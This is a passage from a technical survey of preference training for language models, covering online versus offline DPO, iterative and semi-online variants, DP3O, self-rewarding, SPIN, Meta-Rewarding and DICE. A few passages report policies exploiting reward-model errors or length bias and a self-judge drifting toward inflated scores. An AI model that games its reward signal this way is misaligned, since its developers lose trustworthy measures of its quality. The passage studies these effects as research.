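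Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain the difficulty in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* using the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing a dataset cannot add information about its source. Sampling new responses from the policy adds no information about preferences either, because nobody has judged those responses. Fitting a reward model first can therefore only lose information.

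They also prove a sharper version. DPO fits the policy's implicit reward with the same loss that fits a reward model. Suppose the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and training always finds the optimum. Then the best-fitting reward model is also the best-fitting implicit reward, and the optimal policy for it is the one that offline DPO finds. This holds for any number of pairs, even if they include few of the possible responses. If fresh responses help in practice, one of these assumptions must fail, either because training stops short of the optimum or because a reward model and a policy learn different things from the same pairs.

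### The gap at equal divergence

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) measured the gap between online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. To control the preferences, they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on human labels and used it in place of people to relabel the response pairs. The offline run trained a policy with 770 million parameters on the relabelled pairs. The online run fitted a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, to those pairs, then trained the policy on the policy's own responses, sampled at every update and labelled by this smaller model. Both runs used the IPO loss, which is related to the DPO loss but uses a squared error instead of the log-sigmoid. The golden model judged the results against a fixed, strong baseline policy.

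A policy that trains for longer also moves further from the SFT model, so the team compared win rates at equal KL divergence from it. The four datasets were OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. On all four, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away, because both runs optimised an imperfect substitute for the golden preferences. The online policies generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak, with the widest gaps on summaries and helpfulness. If anything, the comparison favoured the offline runs, because the team tried many combinations of learning rate, β and run length for them but used one fixed setting for the online runs.

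They then tested five possible explanations.

An online run covers a wider range of responses because the policy keeps changing. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since both start from the same weights and take the same steps. In random order, the same pairs were little better than the original offline data on three of the datasets, but came close to the online result on the Chatbot Arena data. Performance dropped only once the order was thoroughly mixed. The same labelled responses therefore seem to help more when the policy trains on them at about the time it would have written them.

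The quality of the original responses may have been too low. To test this, the team sampled new pairs from the finished online policy, which was far better than the SFT model, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly. In theory, the optimal policy from offline training should beat the policy that generated the data, but this assumes that the data cover every possible response. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model, where training begins.

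Poor classification does not seem to explain why offline policies lag behind online ones. A policy can classify a pair of responses by preferring the one with the higher implicit reward. Offline policies agreed with the golden model on about 60% to 70% of the training pairs, compared with about 70% to 90% for the separate preference models. But accuracy was hardly related to win rate among the offline runs, and the online policies wrote the best responses even though they classified the original pairs no better than chance.

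The IPO and DPO losses push the probability of the losing response down as well as the winner's up. When the team instead used plain fine-tuning on the winner of each pair, the gap between online and offline training remained except on the Chatbot Arena data. With fine-tuning, though, the shuffled online pairs did about as well as the online run, so coverage may explain most of the gap in that case.

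The gap between online and offline training persisted in policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, although it narrowed slowly as model size increased. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed faster on two of three tasks, so data order may matter less for larger models.

After these tests, the main remaining explanation is how closely the data match the current policy. Training acts directly only on the responses in the pairs, so a pair affects the policy's output most when the policy often writes responses like those. In the experiments, the original preferred responses became less probable in every run, most steeply in offline training.

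### How fresh the responses have to be

If light shuffling does no harm, generating new responses at every update may be unnecessary. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generator, the model that produces the responses. Fully online training has $s = 1$. Offline training never refreshes the generator, so all responses come from the starting model, which here was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team also ran GRPO online for comparison.

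For maths, a program checked each final answer, and each pair consisted of a random correct solution and a random incorrect one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three test sets, averaged over 50 sampled solutions per problem.

| Method | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
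| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the online gain on MATH500, and refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. At 64 problems per update, 100 updates cover 6,400 problems, so these refreshes were still more frequent than in the iterative recipes described earlier, which used about 20,000 prompts per round.

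These maths runs differ in their reference policy as well as in the freshness of their responses. The semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference policy whenever they updated the generator, while the offline run kept it fixed. At $s = 1$ the reference is always the current policy, so nothing in the loss pulls the policy back towards the starting model. Some of the improvement over offline DPO may come from the policy being freer to move away from that model.

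The chat experiment is a cleaner comparison because all the DPO runs used the same fixed reference model and β. Training used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair. The runs lasted up to 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each, or 48 passes over the full set, and the team kept the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward on held-out prompts. The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, each with two versions of GPT-4 as the judge.

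| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

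Online DPO beats offline DPO in every column, by between 12 and 30 points. Whether it also beats GRPO depends on the judge. On Arena-Hard, online DPO leads GRPO by 60.1 to 55.0 with the older judge but trails by 50.4 to 54.3 with GPT-4o, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. The effect of refresh frequency also depends on the judge. Going from $s = 10$ to $s = 5$ makes almost no difference on Arena-Hard with the older judge, but adds nearly seven points with GPT-4o.

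Online DPO on chat alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 32.0 to 62.8, with GPT-4o as the judge, but lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0% and on AMC23 from 23.7% to 15.0%. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on maths first and chat second, AlpacaEval 2 reached 78.8 and MATH500 fell to 33.3%. Meta's own 70-billion-parameter model scored only 43.5 on AlpacaEval 2 but 67.2% on MATH500, about twice the accuracy. Mixing both kinds of prompt in every batch avoided most of the loss, and the resulting model scored 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 57.3% on MATH500. The team did not report maths results for offline training on chat, so the loss may have little to do with using fresh responses.

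These gains do not resolve the information puzzle, because each label on a fresh response added information that the offline run never received. The reward model had learned from other data, and the maths checker used the correct answers. An experiment that tests the puzzle has to give both training methods the same preference pairs and no other information.

### What a separate preference model adds

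The 2026 paper on preference distillation by Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that proposed the exploration bonus, meets that condition. They used a golden reward model built on Mistral 7B to relabel pairs from Anthropic's dialogues. Their policies and the preference model that labelled responses in the loop all started from a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight responses per prompt.

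Zhang and colleagues call the separate network an *explicit* preference model and the policy's own implicit reward an *implicit* one. Trained on the same pairs, the explicit model came closer to the golden model's preference probabilities and was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 sampled responses. They conclude that iterative training succeeds because of this better model as well as the fresh responses.

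If so, an offline method should be able to borrow part of the benefit. Their proposal, DP3O, keeps the original pairs but replaces the all-or-nothing labels with a blend of the label and the explicit model's estimate. Let $\hat p$ be the explicit model's probability that the labelled winner is better, and $p_\theta$ the policy's implied preference for that winner. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,q \log p_\theta + (1-q)\log(1-p_\theta)\,\big], \qquad q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p.$$

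With α = 1, DP3O is ordinary DPO. With a smaller α, a pair's weight in the gradient changes from $1 - p_\theta$ to $q - p_\theta$, which reaches zero when the policy's implied preference $p_\theta$ equals the target $q$. If α = 0 and the explicit model gives the winner a 60% chance, training stops widening the margin at 0.41, which at the paper's β of 0.05 means log ratios about 8 apart. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin, however close the two responses were in quality. If the explicit model gives the labelled winner less than a 50% chance ($\hat p < 0.5$), DP3O at α = 0 trains the policy to favour the labelled loser.

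Their results can be grouped by whether the policy trained on fresh responses and whether training used a separate preference model. The figures are win rates according to the golden reward model, averaged over comparisons with the SFT model's responses and with the dataset's preferred responses.

| | Fixed pairs | Three rounds of fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| No separate preference model | 63.3 (DPO) | 66.8 (iterative DPO, labelled by the policy) |
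| Separate model's probabilities | 68.0 (DP3O) | 74.3 (iterative DP3O) |

Ordinary iterative DPO, in which the separate model only picks a winner and a loser, reached 72.7. Fresh responses and the separate model each improve the score alone, and each adds more when combined with the other. Fresh responses add 3.5 points without the separate model and 6.3 with it, while the separate model adds 4.7 points on fixed pairs and 7.5 over three rounds.

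DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, including the preference model. That is 42% less time than iterative DPO, which took 2.67 hours, but more than offline DPO, which took 0.92. Zhang and colleagues call the performance of DP3O and iterative DPO comparable. This is fair for the comparison with the SFT model, which DP3O beat 82.7% of the time and iterative DPO 84.3%. The difference was larger against the preferred responses in the dataset, where DP3O won 53.2% of the time and iterative DPO 61.1%. On average, DP3O closes half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO.

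### Why a score may be easier to learn than a policy

The explicit model may do better because it overfits less. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on randomly assigned labels for three passes over the data. DPO memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model's loss stayed close to that of guessing. They attribute this to the output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the explicit version of their smaller model and 103 million in the policy. However, the test may partly measure how quickly each model memorises. An implicit reward adds up log ratios over hundreds of tokens, so a small change in the weights can change it a lot, and the explicit model might also have memorised the labels in a longer run.

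Swamy and colleagues favour the more general explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model needs fewer examples to learn a good scoring rule, even if it has the same architecture as the policy. Optimising the policy against that reward model narrows the search to policies that are best under some simple scoring rule, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies.

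Their experiments on summarising Reddit posts used DPO for both online and offline training, with Pythia models. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same pairs. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post and paired the best with the worst. GPT-4o judged the results, and online DPO scored 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO. The gap stayed about the same when they reduced the number of pairs. Labelling extra prompts nearly tripled the training set but brought almost no further gain. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is indeed simpler than writing them.

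The hypothesis predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, for which a round of online DPO added about one point to the offline policy's win rate. In a second test, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. To predict this score, a reward model would need enough information to produce the human-written summary itself, so judging would be as hard as writing. Online DPO gave no improvement over the offline policy in this test.

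Both results fit the hypothesis, but they could have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset can cover more of them and fresh samples add less. And a reward model that cannot predict ROUGE-L will produce poor labels, which alone would make the online round useless, however hard or easy the summaries are to write.

### Which explanations hold up

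Tang and colleagues found that a policy's accuracy in classifying old pairs does not predict its win rate. This is compatible with the claim that a better preference model matters, because that claim concerns the labeller's accuracy on new responses in the loop. Both teams found a separate preference model more accurate than a policy used as a classifier, though Tang and colleagues' model took both responses as input together, which may have given it an extra advantage.

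But a better labeller cannot be the whole explanation. In the shuffling experiment, the separate preference model had labelled every pair, yet on three of the four datasets the pairs lost most of their value when they were used in the wrong order. Swamy and colleagues found similar evidence. When the original pairs came from the SFT model itself, a round of online DPO starting from that model only matched offline DPO. A round starting from the offline DPO policy, which had moved away from the data, improved that policy.

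The best-supported account therefore combines the two. A separate model generalises better from the pairs than the policy's implicit reward does, and fresh sampling applies that model to the responses the policy currently tends to produce. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, which limits the information in the data but not how much of it a training procedure uses. Coverage probably contributes too, given the results with the Chatbot Arena data and the larger policies. Higher-quality responses alone do not help much, and neither Tang and colleagues' larger models nor their alternative loss removed the gap in general.

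Theory also gives a reason to expect fresh responses to help. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that any offline method that samples only from the base policy can face an exponentially larger overhead than on-policy DPO. Like Xie and colleagues' result on exploration, this concerns the worst case and does not predict the size of the gap in an ordinary run.

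### When fresh responses do not help

A model may be too weak to learn much from its own responses. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared preference pairs from the public UltraFeedback dataset with pairs sampled from the model being trained. The same small comparison model, PairRM, labelled both sets. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round.

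| Model | Before training | Public pairs | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, SFT version | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Only the strongest of the three models did better with its own responses. Zephyr did better with the public pairs in the first round, but a second round on its own responses then raised its score to 33.3, compared with 23.8 for a second round on public pairs. Sun and colleagues infer that a model first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer, and then high-quality ones to refine its behaviour. A simpler explanation is that a weak model rarely writes good responses, so it can learn little from even its best samples until training on other models' responses has made it reasonably good. Phi-2's changes are small and may be mostly noise.

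In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, offline DPO did better than online DPO. On Danish tasks, offline DPO improved the 9-billion-parameter model EuroLLM by about 0.6 points, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting level. *CroCo* attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit the errors of an external reward model. That can't be true of external reward models in general, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used one and saw large gains, at least on benchmarks. Whether it happens may depend on how well the reward model judges the responses it scores.

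Zhang and colleagues tested that dependence by flipping some of the labels used to train the preference model. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than offline DPO (54.4% against 49.1%), though DP3O did better than both at 59.6%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO won 37.6% of comparisons and iterative DPO only 11.3%. Iterative DPO's win rate had fallen from round to round, and its responses ended up worse than the SFT model's. An offline run trains on wrong labels only for a fixed set of responses, but in an iterative run the faulty preference model labels new responses and so steers training in every round.

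## Who or what labels the responses

The labels in an iterative run can come from people, a reward model, a stronger language model, a program that checks answers, or the policy itself.

### People, reward models and AI feedback

People are the most direct source of information about human preferences, but they are slow and expensive. Three rounds of Dong and colleagues' recipe, with eight responses per prompt, produce 480,000 responses, and each round of training has to wait for its labels. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) report in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that Meta used over a million human annotations to develop its Llama 2 chat models. They also argue that human judgement may become a bottleneck as models overtake the people who rate them.

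Once trained on a batch of human labels, a reward model can label any number of new responses at little cost, but its labels reflect its biases. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter policy had a length-controlled win rate of 25.5% on AlpacaEval 2 before preference training. The win rate was 24.6% after one round with labels from Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, and 27.9% after a round that included the policy's own labels. The researchers suspect that the reward model favoured long responses.

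A reward model can also become outdated as the policy changes. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained theirs in every round. The reward model scored each step of a mathematical solution, and they obtained its new training labels by querying DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight language model, about 7,500 times per round. Over three rounds, the policy's average score on four maths tests rose from 56.7% to 65.8%. Each updated reward model was also slightly better than the previous one at picking the best of 64 solutions.

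DeepSeek-V3's role here is an example of AI feedback, in which a language model judges the responses. In an early version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a language model judged responses against written principles, a reward model learned from those judgements, and reinforcement learning then trained the policy. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which AI and human feedback gave roughly equal results. Many of the offline runs described earlier also used AI feedback, because their UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4.

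A strong language model used as a judge needs no preference data of its own, but it has to read every response. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) lists this as the main drawback of using a stronger model this way. The wording of the judge's instructions also affects how well it agrees with people. When Yuan and colleagues tried two scoring prompts on the same fine-tuned model, one gave 65.1% agreement with human rankings and the other 26.6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the second prompt probably produced many tied scores.

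### Checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can label responses by comparing their final answers with a known one. Pang, Yuan and colleagues did this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), using Llama-2-70B-Chat on the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. In each round, the policy wrote 30 solutions per problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer. Solutions with the right answer became winners, and those with a wrong answer losers. The researchers dropped problems that had no wrong solution. They also added the dataset's human-written solution to the winners, so that even the hardest problems had a winner. With ten pairs per problem, each round had 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

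Training used the previous round's model as the reference policy and added a term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right].$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the winner's length in tokens, and α was 1. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winner. It penalises any fall in the winner's probability, which the DPO loss by itself allows.

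Accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four. Plain DPO on the first round's pairs reached only 61.8%. The winners' log probabilities fell during training with plain DPO but rose with the extra term. On MATH, a set of competition problems, three rounds with the extra term raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8%, while plain DPO left it at 12.4%. Falling winner probabilities therefore seem to reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks, where one wrong token can spoil a solution.

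The size of the effect is surprising given how small the added term is. At β = 0.1, the DPO term initially pushes up the winner's log probability with a strength of 0.05, while the added term contributes only 0.005 for a 200-token solution. A likely explanation is that two solutions to the same problem share much of their wording, so the two halves of the DPO gradient largely cancel, while nothing opposes the added term.

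Tu and colleagues applied the same kind of labelling to a newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with plain DPO and 8,000 problems. Six rounds raised its average on five maths benchmarks from 32.0% to 48.2%. A reinforcement learning run from the same base model, also with 8,000 problems, reached 48.8% but used 32 H100 GPUs for a day and a half. The DPO run took less than a day on four slower A800s. The scores are too close to rank the methods, because one benchmark has only 30 questions and another only 40, but DPO clearly used less compute.

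Labels from answer checking were also about as useful as those from trained reward models. After one round of DPO, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 63.0% on four tests with answer checking and between 62.2% and 64.0% with various reward models. The starting model mattered far more than the labeller, as Llama-3.1-8B began at 25.4% and scored no higher than 26.5% with any of them.

The main limitation of labelling responses by whether their final answers are correct is that most requests have no single right answer. Bad reasoning can also lead to a correct answer, particularly in multiple-choice tests, where a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Pang and colleagues nevertheless used this method to raise accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, from 77.8% to 86.7%.

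### The policy as its own labeller

Yuan and colleagues trained a single model to write responses and to score them. They started from the Llama 2 70B base model and used human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The seed data had two parts:

- 3,200 prompts with highly ranked human responses, which taught the model to follow instructions.
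- 1,630 examples of evaluating a response. A model fine-tuned on the first part wrote these evaluations, and the team kept those whose scores put the responses in the same order as the human rankings.

The scoring prompt awards a response up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expert knowledge with nothing superfluous. The model writes a short justification and then the total. Because the total varies each time it is sampled, the team averaged three sampled totals.

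In each round of DPO, the policy generated four responses to every new prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair unless their scores tied. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. Fine-tuning on seed data counts as the first of the paper's three iterations, so two of them used DPO.

| | After seed data | After first DPO round | After second DPO round |
|---|---|---|---|
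| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mean response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The second row attracted the most interest because the model became a better labeller without any further training on evaluation, although most of its skill came from human data. Training on the evaluation examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of DPO added only 3.0 points.

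The win rates in the first row are hard to interpret because they aren't corrected for length, and the third row shows that responses more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length may explain part of the gain. They also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. Three of them judged each pair, and the later models did better against a fine-tuned baseline, as they had when GPT-4 was the judge. This gives some reassurance, but the sample is small, the raters were the authors, and people may also favour longer responses.

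The loop also relied on outside models. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences, wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 helped choose which checkpoint to keep from each round. Gains were small on mathematics and logical reasoning, and over the two DPO rounds accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge and from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K.

Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tested one model in one setting, ran no safety evaluation, and did not establish whether the policy had learned to exploit its own scoring. They also expected the improvement to level off.

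### SPIN, Meta-Rewarding and DICE

Three related methods change where the label comes from.

SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, needs no judgement at all. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, take an ordinary fine-tuning dataset and pair each response in it with one from the current policy. The dataset's response always wins. Training uses the DPO loss with the previous round's model as the reference, and if it finds the optimum, the next policy is

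$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of responses in the dataset. The update raises the probability of whatever the policy writes too rarely and lowers that of whatever it writes too often. At β = 1, one perfect round would reproduce the dataset's distribution, while a larger β approaches it gradually. Once the two distributions match, winners and losers are indistinguishable and learning stops, so the dataset sets a ceiling.

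In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14% to 63.16% over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and the last two together added about one. The paper describes the winning responses as human, but in this experiment they came from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. The policy was learning to imitate a stronger model, so the result is weak evidence that a model can improve without a stronger one.

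Meta-Rewarding also trains the policy's judgement. The policy judges each of its responses 11 times, writing a justification and a score each time. For the response whose scores vary most, it compares the judgements in pairs and chooses the more accurate one in each pair. The best and worst judgements form a preference pair, and DPO trains on these pairs alongside the usual pairs of responses. To limit length growth, the method chooses the shortest of the responses with scores near the top as the winner.

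The meta-judge became biased towards higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7, which left little room to separate good responses from better ones. The team trained the judge only in the first two of four rounds. After the fourth, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on 170 pairs was 57.4%, compared with 56.0% for the original model and 53.0% for a self-rewarding run without judge training. With so few pairs, these differences could be due to chance.

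DICE, introduced in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), uses DPO's implicit reward instead of a written score. It starts from a model trained with one round of DPO on external preference data. The reward for a new response is β times the log ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the previous one. The policy writes 16 responses per prompt, and those with the highest and lowest rewards form a pair. A length penalty makes the preferred and rejected responses equally long on average, and the training data also includes some of the original preference pairs.

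The log ratio measures what the last round of training changed, so a DICE round largely extends that change. Suppose the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model with this reward, and ignore the length penalty and the old pairs. The formula for the optimal policy then gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}.$$

If the first round multiplied the odds of one response over another by 20, the second would multiply them by 20 again. This resembles the momentum that He and colleagues added to iterative DPO, but without new outside labels to correct the direction.

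The log ratio was nevertheless a good labeller at first. On 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. A reward model trained from the same base model on the same pairs agreed 62.4% of the time, and one trained on 555,000 pairs agreed 65.6% of the time. This conflicts with the evidence in the previous section that a separate preference model learns more from the same data. The comparison covered only one pair of models and used GPT-4o's judgements as the standard, but it suggests that a separate model is not always better.

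### Why the gains run out

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in the first row and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in the others.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers (Pang and colleagues) | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| Self-rewarding with length control | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |
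| DICE, Zephyr-7B | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 | – |
| DICE, Llama-3-8B | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 | – |

DICE lost most of its gain in the third round with both models. Raw win rates fell too, so the length adjustment does not explain the loss. When the same Llama model scored its responses with a written prompt instead of the log ratio, its win rate also fell in the third round, from 21.80% to 16.86%, which was below where it had started. The problem is therefore not specific to the log ratio. The DICE team suspects that using the same prompts in every round contributed.

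Pang and colleagues also reused their prompts. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because for many questions the policy no longer produced a wrong answer. They raised the sampling temperature in later rounds to get more errors. Tu and colleagues did the same when progress had nearly stopped after three rounds, and saw further gains. Another round helped more than extra data from the same model. On GSM8K, doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, while a second round gave 78.0%.

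Written scores can stop distinguishing between responses that still differ in quality. Once most responses score close to five, the choice of winner depends on small, noisy differences. Meta-Rewarding is the only method in the table still improving quickly in its fourth round, but its judge had not been trained since the second, so that last gain is hard to attribute to the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and the self-rewarding baseline at 27.3%, each with an error margin of about two points.

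Improvement can continue for longer than this. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes four rounds of self-training for a model that judges responses about images. The first round improved its performance by an average of 10%, and later rounds by about 3% each. The share of generated examples that passed the filter grew from 19% to 43%, which provided more training data.

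### What the theory of self-rewarding proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. They don't model a written score. The reward is the log probability that the current policy gives to its own response, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x)$. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy, with $\pi_t$ as the reference, gives

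$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Each round raises the probabilities to a power and rescales them. At β = 1, if one of two responses starts with a probability of 60%, its probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96% over three rounds, whether or not it is the better response.

The main theorem concerns this growing confidence. Let $y^*_t(x)$ be the policy's most likely response in round $t$, $n$ the number of examples per round, and $\kappa_0$ the average of $1/\pi_0(y^*_0(x)\mid x)$ over prompts, which is large when the starting model is unsure of itself. After $T$ rounds, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

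$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y^*_T(x)\mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \quad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

As $n$ grows, the share of prompts on which the policy still assigns low probability to its most likely response shrinks. The influence of the starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. A companion result shows that a single round can fail if the starting model assigns too little probability to its most likely response. Neither result involves human preferences.

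The theorem requires a small β and assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy. It also assumes that, in every round, the most likely response to each prompt has a probability of at least $c$ and a log probability at least γ above the runner-up's. For long responses, $c$ is tiny. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about $7\times10^{-10}$. Ignoring γ and δ, $n$ would then have to exceed a billion for the bound to be informative.

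The assumption about $c$ also weakens the case for repeated rounds. It applies to the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and $B_T$ cannot exceed $A$ even when $T = 1$. Further rounds therefore improve the bound by at most a factor of two. The theorem gives little support to Fu and colleagues' claim that self-rewarding works because the starting model's influence fades.

### New information or sharpening

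The data-processing inequality implies that a policy that labels its own responses cannot create information about human preferences, but it can make better use of the information it already has. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) introduces the term *sharpening* for shifting a model towards the responses it rates highest. Sharpening helps if the model has hidden knowledge, meaning that its ratings track quality but it rarely produces the responses it would rate highest.

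Pang and colleagues' results show how large this hidden knowledge can be. Before training, Llama-2-70B-Chat solved 55.6% of the GSM8K test problems with a single answer and 70.7% when the most common of 32 answers was used, which required no outside labels. Training that used the correct answers to label responses raised single-answer accuracy to 81.6%. This suggests that the correct answers added something the model's own consensus lacked, although repeatedly training the model towards its own most common answers might also have raised accuracy above 70.7%.

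More recent evidence also suggests that a policy's own judgements are very useful for training it. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning on its own judgements did nearly as well on four benchmarks as when it was trained with judges of up to 30 billion parameters. The policy's judgements may have been nearly as good as those of the larger judges, or the training may have been unable to make use of the larger judges' better judgements.

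Sharpening also strengthens errors that the model makes consistently. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that biases may grow when one model both generates and judges. The meta-judge's rapid drift towards high scores is an example. Self-labelling is most promising where the model judges better than it writes, which can be checked with a modest number of human rankings. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, human input included the rankings behind the 1,630 evaluation examples and the five criteria in the scoring prompt. The DPO rounds then applied that information to thousands of new responses.

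## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes and where it fails

DPO fits preference labels from any source with the Bradley-Terry model. The model assumes that each response has a single score, regardless of which response it is compared with, so preferences cannot form cycles. It also assumes that the sigmoid function converts differences in score to probabilities, and that one set of scores describes everyone who supplied labels.

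### Scores, curves and cycles

Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If response A beats response B 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats a third response to the same prompt, C, 60% of the time, then under the model A must beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. The model gives this probability without anyone comparing A with C, which is convenient because few of the possible pairs are labelled.

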